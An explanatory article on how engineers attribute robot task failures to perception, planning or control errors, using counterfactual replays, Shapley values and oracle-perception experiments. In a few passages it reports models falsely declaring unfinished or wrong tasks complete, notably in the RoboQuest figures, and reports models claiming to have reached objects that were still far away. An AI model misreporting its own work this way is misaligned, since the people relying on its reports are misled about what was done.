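# Attributing robot task failures to grounding errors or planning errors

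## Grounding errors, planning errors and control errors

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has to connect the words to what its cameras show, choose a series of steps, and carry them out with arms, hands or wheels. It can go wrong at any of these points. Failure attribution means assigning a failed attempt, or a share of many failed attempts, to the component or type of error responsible. Engineers need it to know what to repair. It also matters for safety, since a robot that never detected a hand on the stove needs different work from one that detected it and moved anyway.

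Published results are often coarser than that. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) note in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that evaluators judge many robot models mainly by whether the robot eventually succeeds. For example, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports success rates for language models controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The success rate is the share of episodes that meet the task's goal condition, and an episode is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to a stop or a time limit. For the dishwasher task, the dish must rest in the rack with the robot's hands away from it. Each model had five practice runs per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes in each of ten tasks.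 The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

The results by task help a little in narrowing down what went wrong in the other 39 episodes. All 39 failures were in six tasks, because GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor, and every model reached the goal in every navigation episode. Ten of the failures were in laundry, where no model finished with even one item in the washing machine. The dishwasher went almost as badly, with only five dishes ending up in the rack in 90 episodes across all the models. But a dish could be outside the rack because the robot overlooked it, took the steps in the wrong order, or dropped it on the way. Artificial Analysis also awards partial credit, which raises GPT-6.2 Astra's score to 71.0 out of 100, but this measures how far an attempt got and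 doesn't show why it got no further.

### One instruction, three failures

In this example, a robot is told to "put the mug in the dishwasher". The mug is on the counter beside a kettle, and the dishwasher is shut. The robot is modular, meaning its perception, planning and control are separate parts with readable outputs between them.

The perception component turns the camera image into a description: a mug on the counter, 60 cm ahead and to the left of the kettle; a dishwasher under the counter, door closed. Engineers often store this description as a scene graph, a structured list of objects, their states and the relations between them. The planner takes the description and the instruction and produces a list of steps: open the dishwasher, pull out the rack, pick up the mug, place it in the rack. The controller then turns each step into movement by setting where the gripper goes, how hard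 it closes and when it lets go.

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, can both describe the scene and plan. In the benchmark *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one model describes the current image, reflects on its earlier actions, reasons about the goal, writes a plan in words and converts the plan into executable actions. *HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) separates deciding from moving more sharply. Its VLM lists the visible objects with rough distances and picks one elementary skill, such as turning by a given angle, and a separate motion generator produces the next half-second of body movement. Li, Gu and colleagues chose this design because, when a robot fails, it is hard to tell whether the VLM chose badly or the motor controller lost its balance. A vision-language-action model (VLA), by contrast, is trained end to end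 to turn images and an instruction into robot movements, usually with no readable description or plan in between.

If the mug is white and sits on a white counter, the perception component may list the kettle and the dishwasher but no mug. The planner then has no mug to plan with, and the robot gives up or searches the cupboards. This is a grounding error, a wrong link between the instruction and the physical scene, in which the robot misses, misidentifies or mislocates an object, place, state or distance. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which a fork that blends into a tabletop may go unrecognised unless the camera comes close, and planning then starts from a state that lacks an object the task requires. The planner may be faultless. A closer look, a second camera angle, or a detector trained on more low-contrast crockery would help.

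Suppose instead that the description is correct and includes the closed door, but the planner outputs these steps: pick up the mug, place it in the rack, open the dishwasher. The robot reaches the closed door holding the mug and stops. This is a planning error, a wrong choice or order of steps given a correct account of the scene and the request. The repair is a stronger planning model, or a check that each step's preconditions hold before the robot starts to move; a better camera would not help.

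A control error is a correct step carried out badly, such as a collision or a slipped grasp. For example, the description and the plan may both be right, but the mug slips out of the gripper halfway to the rack. Fixing this means changing the gripper pads, the grip force or the software that drives the joints. Better control can improve results even if the planner stays the same. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they must drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.

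All three episodes end with the mug outside the dishwasher, but fixing the error in one would not have prevented the failure in either of the others. In *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026), the researchers read each failed episode from the start, find the first error from which the robot never recovered, and classify it by the smallest change that would have prevented it. They concede that the labels are a matter of judgement, because a log records only the program's measurements, which may differ from what happened.

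### Why a success rate cannot identify the component

Suppose control never fails. Robot A grounds its instructions correctly in 70% of episodes and plans correctly in 90% of those, so its success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Robot B grounds correctly in 90% of episodes and plans correctly in 70% of those, so its success rate is also 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

| Out of 100 episodes | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
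| Successes | 63 | 63 |
| Failures with a grounding error | 30 | 10 |
| Failures with a planning error alone | 7 | 27 |
| Successes if grounding were perfect | 90 | 70 |
| Successes if planning were perfect | 70 | 90 |

Perfecting perception would gain 27 points on robot A and 7 on robot B, but a team can't tell from the 63% figure which robot it has. Robot A has 30 failures with a grounding error, but perfect grounding would recover only 27 of them. If its planning goes wrong one time in ten regardless of what happened before, the other 3 would have failed anyway.

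When control errors are included, the success rate is the product of three probabilities: correct grounding, correct planning given correct grounding, and correct control given both. The success rate alone cannot determine all three. A robot that is right 85% of the time at each stage succeeds in about 61% of episodes, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the humanoid. A robot with perfect grounding and planning and a controller that works 61% of the time would have the same success rate. Running more episodes would measure that rate more precisely but would not show how the failures divide among the three stages. The formula also simplifies real tasks, in which a robot can look again and recover from a misreading, and a long task offers many chances for each kind of error.

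*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated kitchens on tasks where the robot must first find something out, such as which drawer holds the target. The paper states that aggregate success rates cannot isolate a single capability, and its results show this. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 13.8% of its 500 episodes and GPT-6.1 Sol in 12.2%, but they failed in different ways. Opus 5.5 called a stop in 48.6% of episodes, against 3.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol far more often declared unfinished or wrong work complete (62.8% against 31.6%) or ran out of its allotted decisions (21.6% against 1.2%). A gap between two success rates is also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 1.7 times as often as Opus 5.5 on the full tasks, although the two were level, at 80% and 81%, when their physical skills were tested in isolation.

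### Cases on the boundary

The white mug and the shut door are clear examples, but failure logs also contain episodes that two careful people would classify differently. Published error taxonomies put such episodes in different categories.

A house has two identical dining tables, and the robot sets the mug on the wrong one. *OntoPlan* (2026), which describes a system that plans over structured descriptions of buildings, classifies this as a grounding error. In one failed task, the system chose dining_table_58 instead of dining_table_57, the benchmark's intended target, but the steps that followed were correct. The classification seems right if the user had said "the table by the window", because that instruction identified one table and the robot chose the other.

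If the user said only "the table", the words and the image together do not settle which one, and the sensible step was to ask. In the experiments of *SG-CoT* (2026), the planner has just two actions, which are to ask a question or to pick something up and place it. Faced with two valid red blocks, a model may still take one arbitrarily. By the definitions above, that is a planning error, because the model chose the wrong step. The error is also common. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models for robots hold back when they should, counts 964 responses in which the model picked one plausible target without asking. *Guardian* (2025), on detecting failed manipulation, lists "wrong object manipulated" as both a planning failure and an execution failure. It is a planning failure if the plan already named the wrong object, and an execution failure if the robot took the wrong one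 while following a correct plan.

The fault can also lie in the task, when the user did not give the robot the information it needed and the robot had no way to ask. Such failures are not rare. *OpenRUA* (2026) attributes 238 of the 413 failed episodes it analyses (58%) to task criteria and undocumented machine behaviour. Examples include a numerical threshold that the benchmark required and the robot's model missed, and a freezer door that closed while the robot was fetching another tray.

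A robot may stop because the goal seems reached when it isn't. For example, it may release a mug that comes to rest on the open dishwasher door, just short of the rack, and then report that it has finished. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), bad placement accounts for 49% of all failures, and in 93% of those the program finishes without an error while the object is in the wrong place.

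The bad placement is a control error. But the robot could have picked the mug up again, so its failure to notice also needs a label, and the sources disagree on which. Yang and colleagues call it a reasoning error when a model ends a task before completing the goal. *Embodied Turing Machines* lists a wrong final check under perception. Li and colleagues' VLMs sometimes reported reaching objects that were still far away. They attribute such failures to a lack of what they call embodied self-awareness, which they distinguish from trouble recognising the target.

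Liu and colleagues have the most explicit rule. If the robot stopped before its cameras had shown the deciding evidence, the failure counts as missing evidence; if it stopped afterwards, the failure counts as a wrong decision. A computer can apply this rule without human judgement, because an object counts as seen once it covers at least 150 pixels of one image at sufficient brightness. But an object can be in the image without the model recognising what it shows. If a model had the mug on the door in plain view and took it to be in the rack, it made a grounding error in the sense used here. The rule counts this as a wrong decision, just as it does when a model read the scene correctly and stopped anyway. What the model wrote about the scene just before it stopped would help to separate these cases. If it wrote "the mug is in the rack", that points to a grounding error, whereas if it never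 looked, the plan lacked a step.

If the perception component misjudges depth and places a mug 4 cm nearer than it is, the gripper closes on air. On video this looks like a clumsy grasp, and the *RoboQuest* scheme counts a missed grasp as an execution failure. By the definition above it is a grounding error, because the robot mislocated an object. The taxonomy of Yang and colleagues allows two labels. Misjudged depth is a perception error, but an action with the wrong parameters or pose is a planning error, because the planner writes the gripper's coordinates in their manipulation tasks. The label therefore depends partly on what the log contains. Someone who has only the final coordinates will tend to blame the planner, while someone who also has the depth estimate can trace the mistake back to perception.

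The first-error rule assigns a failure to the earliest error that led to it, which here is the depth estimate. An engineer could still object that a wider gripper, or a controller that checks for contact before closing the gripper, would have tolerated the 4 cm error, and that either change may be the easier fix. A simulator can settle part of this dispute because it records the mug's true position. If the estimate matches that position and the gripper still missed, the error is one of control. If the estimate is off by 4 cm, it is the most likely cause, although the gripper might have missed even with the correct position.

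## Counterfactual tests of which error caused a failure

In a counterfactual test, an error counts as the cause of a failure if correcting that error alone would have produced success. To test the 4 cm depth error, an engineer can rewind the episode in a simulator to the moment of the estimate, substitute the true position, and let the robot continue. If the mug now reaches the rack, the depth error caused the failure. If the gripper misses again, something else was also wrong.

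Much of the formal work on this test concerns software agents, which use language models to carry out long tasks by calling tools and passing messages. *CORRECT* (2025) defines a step of a failed run as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct step would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the decisive error is the earliest one. For a robot, a step can be one component's output at one moment, such as a scene description or a plan.

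### Harmless errors and multiple causes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use "error" for a gap between what a component produced and what it should have produced, and "failure" for an unfinished task. Many errors are harmless. For example, a robot that labels a kettle as a teapot has made a grounding error, but it can still put a mug in the dishwasher. Robots also recover from some errors. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedLab*, tested AI models that run science experiments with a simulated robot arm. The researchers ignore errors that a model later corrects, and attribute a failed run to the earliest remaining error after which success is impossible.

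A harder case is a failure with two sufficient causes. Suppose the robot overlooks the white mug, and its planner would in any case have tried to load the rack before opening the door. Correcting only perception would leave the robot at a shut door, and correcting only the plan would leave it without the mug. Neither correction alone prevents the failure, so neither error counts as a cause under the counterfactual test, although both plainly matter. The earlier table had three such episodes for robot A, which made 30 grounding errors but would have gained only 27 successes if they had been corrected. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) names a decisive step only where some single correction would have made the run succeed, so it names none for these failures. Gao and colleagues instead choose the earlier of the two sufficient errors, which here is the overlooked mug.

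Two errors can both pass the test for the same failure. Suppose the depth estimate is 2 cm short, the controller stops another 2 cm short, and the gripper can tolerate an error of 3 cm. Correcting either error would rescue the episode, so a tally of causes would count one failure twice. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that several different interventions could each repair the same failed run of a software agent. They also reviewed 29 cases from a dataset in which people had marked the decisive step, and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In 9 of those 14 cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each of which could contain its own decisive mistake.

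The first-error rule settles such cases by choosing the earliest error, regardless of which error was larger or would be easier to fix. Because robots generally look before they plan and plan before they move, the rule tends to select the perception error when two errors both qualify. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes the earliest step at which a run went wrong from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, and does not expect the two to match exactly.

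Early attributions are sometimes correct, not just an artefact of the rule. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs of software agents and found that the decisive step typically came 28% of the way through. In 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits, but judges placed 31% of their labels on edits, where the wrong idea became visible. Labelling from a log can therefore be biased towards late steps. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, so no single step accounts for the failure well.

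### Replacing components separately and together

An engineer can also replace a component's output with the correct output throughout an episode and count how many more episodes succeed. For example, a robot might attempt 100 tasks and succeed in 40, then repeat the same tasks with perfect perception, with perfect plans, and with both.

| Successes out of 100 | Robot's own plans | Perfect plans |
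|---|---|---|
| Robot's own perception | 40 | 50 |
| Perfect perception | 60 | 90 |

Suppose perfect perception adds 20 successes when it is substituted first, and perfect plans then add 30. In the reverse order, perfect plans add 10 and perfect perception then adds 40. The gain credited to each component therefore depends on the order of replacement. The gains from replacing each component alone sum to 30 successes, but replacing both adds 50, because some episodes succeed only when both components are right.

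The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages each component's gain over every order in which the components can be corrected. Perception gets (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points and planning gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20, which add up to the whole gain of 50. The remaining 10 episodes fail even with both components perfect, so they must have other causes, such as control errors or faulty task criteria.

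With n components, the value of component i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every group of components that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the success rate when the engineer replaces exactly that group. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied the formula to language-model agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, using more than 1,500 tasks, some of them in robot control. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in all four modules and, because they had no perfect modules to insert, substituted the model under test. This took 16 combinations, and each further component doubles the number.

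The Shapley value for perception, 30 points, is an average. It is a reasonable way to share credit but a poor guide to what a team should do next, because the gain a team can expect depends on what else it fixes. A team that can fix only one component should compare the 20 points it would gain from perfect perception with the 10 it would gain from perfect planning. A team that already has perfect plans can expect 40 points from perfect perception.

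The four totals also don't show which corrections each failed episode needed, even if replays are exact and a perfect component never turns a success into a failure. Of the 50 recoverable failures, 20 might need only better perception, 10 only better plans, and 20 both. Alternatively, 10 might need only better perception, 10 might be fixed by either correction, and 30 might need both. Both mixtures give the same table and the same Shapley values.

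Labeling failures by their first error would give very different results. If the perception error comes first wherever both components are at fault, these labels attribute 40 of the 50 failures in the first mixture to perception and 10 to planning. In the second mixture, they attribute all 50 to perception, even though perfect plans alone would have prevented 10 of them. To find out which mixture it has, the team must compare each episode's outcomes across the four conditions.

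Gao and colleagues ran an experiment of this form on five of their laboratory tasks. They replaced the physical work with operations that always succeed, and replaced the choice of method with a handout that gave the procedure and its formulas.

| Success rate (%) | Neither replaced | Method given | Operations executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 20 | 90 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
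| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

The handout added nothing by itself, and once the operations were reliable it lowered every model's success rate. For Kimi K3, the Shapley values are 55 points for the operations and −15 for the method. Gao and colleagues observed that models with the handout followed its steps without adapting to the state of the bench, for example by reading a pointer before the tray stopped moving. The samples are small. Every per-task rate is 0, 50 or 100%, which suggests two runs per task, so a 10-point difference would be a single run. GPT-6 Astra's drop could easily be chance, but Kimi K3's loss of three runs is somewhat better evidence that the handout lowered success.

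### When a better component makes the whole worse

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how correcting one component affects a whole AI system. The system it studied writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions without seeing the image, and a reranker picks the caption that best matches the image. Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output by hand, fed the corrections back into the system, and asked other workers to rate the new captions. The full set of corrections on 1,000 images cost $1,850.

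| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker gained about 1.5 times as much as correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to matter most. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained by correcting all three together, so on average the order of correction mattered much less here than in the 100-episode example.

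However, correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. This difference of seven images in a thousand may be noise, but corrections did make some individual captions worse. For example, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the word, the new caption was worse because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead.

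Nushi and colleagues note that this can happen when engineers have tuned a later component to suppress the errors of an earlier one. The same could happen in a robot arm whose depth camera reads 2 cm short and whose controller has learned to reach 2 cm further. Replacing the camera's estimate with the true depth would make the gripper overshoot, turning a success into a failure. An engineer who looked only at failed episodes would miss this effect.

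In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found a comparable effect in a vision system of the kind used in self-driving cars. One model estimates distances from a pair of cameras, and a second uses those estimates to detect cars. They replaced the first model with one that had a lower average error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detector to match. The detector's average precision, an accuracy score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75, because the new model was better at close range but worse far away, where most of the cars were. Using ground-truth distances raised the score to 68.06. So a small improvement in perception may not help even when perfect perception would help a lot.

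### CanTest

Chen and colleagues' method, CanTest, applies the counterfactual test and the first-error rule to robots that follow directions through a building. Chen and colleagues evaluated three navigation agents, ApexNav, MGDM and Mem2Ego, in simulated homes. Each agent receives a written instruction, for example to leave the kitchen, cross the living room and go through a green door into the bedroom. It sees colour images from the front, left and right, and at each step it moves forward, turns or stops. An episode fails if the agent stops too far from the target or exceeds its step limit.

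CanTest divides each agent into perception, memory, planning and decision (choosing the next movement). Each part has an oracle, which in software testing is a check that distinguishes correct output from incorrect output. Here the oracle also supplies a correct output to replace the agent's own.

| Capability | Source of the expected output | Error at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Labels and positions from an image-annotation model | Average over objects of (label distance − box overlap) |
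| Memory | Record of the expected labels at steps 1 to t − 1 | 1 − similarity of the agent's memory to the record |
| Planning | Route from a navigation program with the full map | 1 − nDTW(planned route, expert route) |
| Decision | Next action in the agent's own previous plan | 1 − match(action taken, action planned) |

A language model assigns the label distance, which runs from 0 for labels with the same meaning to 1 for unrelated or contradictory labels. "Sofa" and "couch" score 0, while "bed" and "microwave" score 0.9. Box overlap is the area shared by the agent's box around an object and the expected box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect reading therefore scores −1 and a completely wrong one scores 1. A language model also rates the similarity of the memories. Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) aligns two routes that may progress at different speeds and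 gives 1 when they match.

After a failed episode, CanTest separately tests each error that the oracles flagged. It keeps everything before the error, replaces only the faulty output with the expected one, and lets the agent continue. If the new episode succeeds, the error counts as a cause. If several errors qualify, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest. In one example, an agent stood in front of the mirror it had to find, failed to recognise it and walked away, which CanTest classified as a perception failure. In a memory failure, an agent sent to another bedroom reached it, forgot that it had started in a different one, and left.

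CanTest also has a language model write test instructions from the rooms and objects in each home, then vary those that look most likely to expose errors. This search found 23% to 34% more failures than VLATest, the strongest of three other test generators. To check the oracles, Chen and colleagues tried to repair the failures by replacing the outputs of the faulty capability. Repair rates ranged from 81% to 97%.

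| Failures repaired | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 84% | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| MGDM | 84% | 82% | 86% | 95% |
| Mem2Ego | 86% | 84% | 90% | 97% |

### How far to trust CanTest's attributions

An attribution can be wrong if the output that replaced the agent's own is wrong. The expected labels for perception come from another model, which can overlook a door or name it wrongly. If that model makes the same mistake as the agent, the test misses the perception error, and if it makes a mistake the agent didn't make, the test may flag a correct reading as an error.

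The planning oracle has a different problem, because it has the whole map and the agent does not. Suppose an agent must find a bedroom it has never seen and comes to two corridors. It tries the left one, but the bedroom is on the right. Trying the left was reasonable, since nothing the agent had seen favoured the right. But its planned route differs from the expert's, so it counts as an error. Replacing the agent's plan with the oracle's then takes it straight to the bedroom, which appears to confirm a planning error when the agent only lacked information.

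The expert's route can also hide a grounding error, because an agent that missed the green door will still go through it if the replacement plan leads there. The first-error rule partly guards against this. Correcting the agent's earlier view of the door may also make the episode succeed, and the failure would then count as a perception error. But if the annotation model missed the door too, the failure is labeled a planning error.

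The decision oracle needs no outside knowledge, because it compares the agent's action with the agent's own plan. Decision failures have the highest repair rates. Chen and colleagues say this is because errors in the earlier capabilities are more complex and spread to later decisions. The reason could equally be that an exact oracle supplies better corrections than an approximate one.

CanTest also corrects only one output at a time, so it may not identify a persistent weakness as a cause. An agent that can't recognise mirrors may miss a mirror in every frame, and correcting one frame doesn't help it in the next. If the episode still fails, CanTest does not count perception as a cause, even though correcting perception in every frame might have made the episode succeed. Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't resolve all ties either. It selects the earliest time step, so it doesn't choose between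 a perception error and a planning error at the same step when correcting either would make the episode succeed.

Under the definition in the paper's appendix, an error counts as a cause only if replacing it turned the failure into a success, so repeating the replacement should repair every attributed failure. Yet about 33 of ApexNav's 250 attributed failures remained failures, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. The replays may not be repeatable, because a model can give different outputs for the same input. The repair experiment may also have replaced outputs differently than the attribution did, or some failures may have been labeled without a successful repair.

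If replays vary, an episode may succeed the second time by luck rather than because of the correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a set of software-agent failures in which rerunning without guidance repaired 6.9%. At that rate, testing 20 irrelevant errors with one independent replay each would produce at least one apparent cause 76% of the time. However, an episode that succeeded by luck would rarely succeed again in a second replay, so if CanTest's repair rates come from fresh replays, most of its attributions are probably not due to luck.

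Canale and Soulis control for this with a placebo. They restore the run to the chosen step and let the agent continue five times after a corrected action and five times after its original action, which is the placebo. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the correction. They discard failures that the placebo repairs more than 20% of the time, and in the failures they keep, the placebo's repair rate averages 3.5%. Adding the same control to CanTest would show how many of its repairs would have happened without the correction.

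When replays vary, the first-error rule can also blame a harmless error. Suppose a robot mislabels a kettle at step 2, which is harmless, and at step 9 turns into the wrong room, as it does in about half of its attempts. Correcting the label and continuing from step 2 gives the robot another chance at step 9, so the episode succeeds about half the time. The first-error rule would then attribute the failure to the kettle label. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem in software agents and proposes the opposite rule, which repeats each step many times and selects the latest one at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. This rule selects step 9, but if two real errors contributed to a failure, it would favour the later one. Shah tested it on small artificial models in which the true cause was known, so its accuracy on robots is unknown.

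CanTest's counts by capability also depend on how it searches for failures. Of the ApexNav failures it attributed, CanTest assigned 29% to perception, 26% to memory, 21% to planning and 24% to decision. But the search gives less weight to any capability that has already produced many failures, which makes the shares more equal. When Chen and colleagues applied the same attribution to randomly generated instructions, decision had the largest share, at 31%, and perception fell to 25%. Neither set of shares estimates what would go wrong in ordinary use, where people choose the instructions.

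These tests also require a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis check that every recorded observation reappears exactly. On a physical robot, nobody can put a dropped mug back precisely where it was, with the same grip and the same light. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles would be difficult to transfer to the physical world, and suggest that people check a few important objects and route points by hand.

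## Experiments that replace perception with ground truth

Replacing perception throughout every episode, as in the earlier 100-episode example, is simpler than correcting single outputs in failed episodes, as CanTest does, because it requires no rewinding and no judgement about individual failures. The robot receives ground-truth scene information, called oracle perception, in place of its own, and the resulting rise in success rate is called the oracle gap. Safety tests also use this design to help distinguish hazards the robot missed from those it ignored.

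### How the comparison works

An engineer first runs the complete robot on a fixed set of episodes in a simulator, then chooses which perceptual output to replace.

| Replaced output | What the robot receives | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | The true object label of every pixel | Wrong distances |
| Depth | The true distance of every pixel | Missed or misnamed objects |
| Object list | The true names of the objects in view | Wrong positions, if the list has none |
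| Distance to goal | The true distance to the target | Failure to recognise the target |

The second run changes only the perceptual input and keeps the same tasks, starting positions, planner, controller and step limit, so the difference in success should be due to that input. In the notation of the Shapley formula, the oracle gap is v(perception alone) − v(nothing replaced).

In the 100-episode example, the gap was 20 points, from 40 successes to 60. This is a net figure, since the true input might have turned 25 failures into successes and 5 successes into failures. As with robot A, the gap can also differ from the number of failures that contain a grounding error. The 40 failures that remain under a complete oracle are easier to interpret because they must come from the plan, the controller or the task itself, although some of them may also have contained a grounding error in the first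 run.

### True depth and true segmentation

*FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) presents a modular system for simulated household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it on the counter. A language component turns the instruction into a list of subtasks. One vision model estimates depth, another segments objects, and the system combines their outputs into a map of 5 cm squares. Fixed rules then steer the robot to the object it needs, or to a likely place to search if that object isn't on the map. Min and colleagues reran the system with ground-truth inputs in 820 episodes in rooms from the training data and 821 in unfamiliar rooms.

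| Success rate (%) | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Own perception | 24.6 | 20.1 |
| True segmentation | 34.0 | 29.4 |
| True depth | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| True segmentation and depth | 43.2 | 55.1 |
| Both, and a true reading of the instruction | 47.4 | 62.5 |

In unfamiliar rooms, true segmentation alone added about 9 points and true depth alone about 11, but together they added 35. The map is only useful if an object has both the right name and the right position, so many episodes needed both corrections. Testing only true depth would have greatly understated how much perception mattered. In familiar rooms, true depth alone added just 2 points, probably because Min and colleagues had tuned the depth model on those rooms.

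Even with all three ground-truth inputs, the system failed in 37.5% of the episodes in unfamiliar rooms. One reason is that it does not search inside closed cupboards and drawers. Correct labels for every visible pixel won't help the robot find a knife in a shut drawer, because it has no step for opening the drawer.

Min and colleagues also classified the failures of the unmodified system. In unfamiliar rooms, they attributed 24.5% of failures to language processing, or about 20 in every 100 episodes. The oracle gap was smaller. Giving the system a correct reading of the instruction raised success by only 7 points, even when vision was already perfect. The results differ because the classification follows the first-error rule and the language component runs first, so a failure counts as a language error even when something else would also have caused it. Perhaps 12 of the 20 had a further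 problem that neither perfect vision nor a correct reading would have solved.

### The main bottleneck depends on the task

*Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig et al., 2024) compares oracle and learned perception across several planners and task types. A simulated robot first explores a house and then receives a request. In static tasks, the object it must move is still where it was during exploration. In other tasks, someone has moved the object and hints at where it went, or the person who wants the object walks away and the robot has to work out where to deliver it.

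The score is success weighted by path length. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores L*/max(L, L*), where L is the length of the robot's path and L* is the length of the path with a perfect plan. A robot that succeeds after walking twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. These are the scores in unfamiliar houses, with 40 tasks of each type.

| Score (%) | Static | Object moved | Person moving |
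|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o planner, learned perception | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-4o planner, oracle perception | 81 | 52 | 38 |
| Perfect plan, learned perception | 36 | 47 | 55 |
| Perfect plan, oracle perception | 98 | 100 | 100 |

For static tasks, oracle perception added 61 points and a perfect plan added 16. For deliveries to a moving person, oracle perception added 25 points and a perfect plan added 42. Both tests used the same robot, detector and planner. A claim that perception is a robot's "bottleneck" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

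The name "oracle perception" is too narrow because these runs also replaced the robot's method of grasping and placing objects with one that always works. Some of the gain attributed to perception therefore comes from control. Min and colleagues separated the two effects in another experiment, which used perfect plans and measured plain success rates on 80 tasks of each type.

| Success rate with a perfect plan (%) | Static | Object moved | Person moving |
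|---|---|---|---|
| True segmentation, perfect manipulation | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| True segmentation, ordinary manipulation | 83 | 78 | 88 |
| Learned segmentation, perfect manipulation | 64 | 54 | 78 |
| Learned segmentation, ordinary manipulation | 49 | 49 | 63 |

In static tasks, learned segmentation alone lowered success by 36 points and ordinary manipulation alone lowered it by 17, so roughly a third of the combined loss was due to control. When the object had moved, the separate losses were 46 and 22 points. Together they exceed the 51 points lost when both were imperfect, so in some of those episodes either weakness alone would have caused failure.

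### Later stages can hide a perception problem

If a robot nearly always drops the object at the end, perfect perception will barely raise its success rate. *HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a task in which a robot must find an object, pick it up, find the right piece of furniture and place the object there. The paper compared skills learned by trial and error in simulation with skills made of hand-written rules. It tested each set with both true segmentation and Detic, a detector that can look for any named object.

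| Episodes that completed each stage (%) | Object found | Picked up | Furniture found | Placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skills, true segmentation | 66.6 | 61.1 | 50.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned skills, Detic | 21.7 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Rule-based skills, true segmentation | 54.1 | 48.5 | 31.5 | 5.1 |
| Rule-based skills, Detic | 28.7 | 15.2 | 5.3 | 0.4 |

Placing the object is the last stage, so the final column is the success rate. The rule-based robot's oracle gap is less than 5 points in that column but 25 points at the finding stage, where it found the object in 29% of episodes with Detic and 54% with true segmentation. The final gap is small because the robot is bad at placing objects, and it would grow if the placing skill were fixed. Reporting the gap at each stage, as Yenamandra and colleagues do, keeps readers from concluding that perception errors matter little because the final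 gap is small.

In *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a language model plans for a simulated robot that shares household chores with a simulated person. When the simulator supplied both movement skills and scene information, 73% of tasks succeeded. Replacing the supplied skills with learned ones lowered this to 57%. When the robot also had to build its description of the house from camera images, success fell to 30%, and the average episode became nearly twice as long.

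Perception therefore accounts for 27 points when skills are imperfect. The gap might be different with perfect skills, because the order of replacement matters, but the results do not include perfect skills with imperfect perception.

The 27-point gap also reflects how the planner responded to bad information. In the robot's description, shelves were sometimes labeled as a table, or a living-room table was assigned to the bedroom. Chang and colleagues found that the planner struggled to correct such mistakes because it read only text and had no image to check it against. They suggest that a VLM might recover better. If so, changing the planner would shrink the oracle gap without any improvement in the perception component.

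### Reaching the goal without stopping

In object-goal navigation, a robot in an unfamiliar home must find any object of a named type, such as a towel, and stop beside it. In *STOPWATCH*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM to do this by copying an exploration program, then traced 3,000 episodes whose goal types were absent from the demonstrations. An episode succeeds if the robot stops less than 0.25 m from a spot with a clear view of the goal, and it fails after 500 actions.

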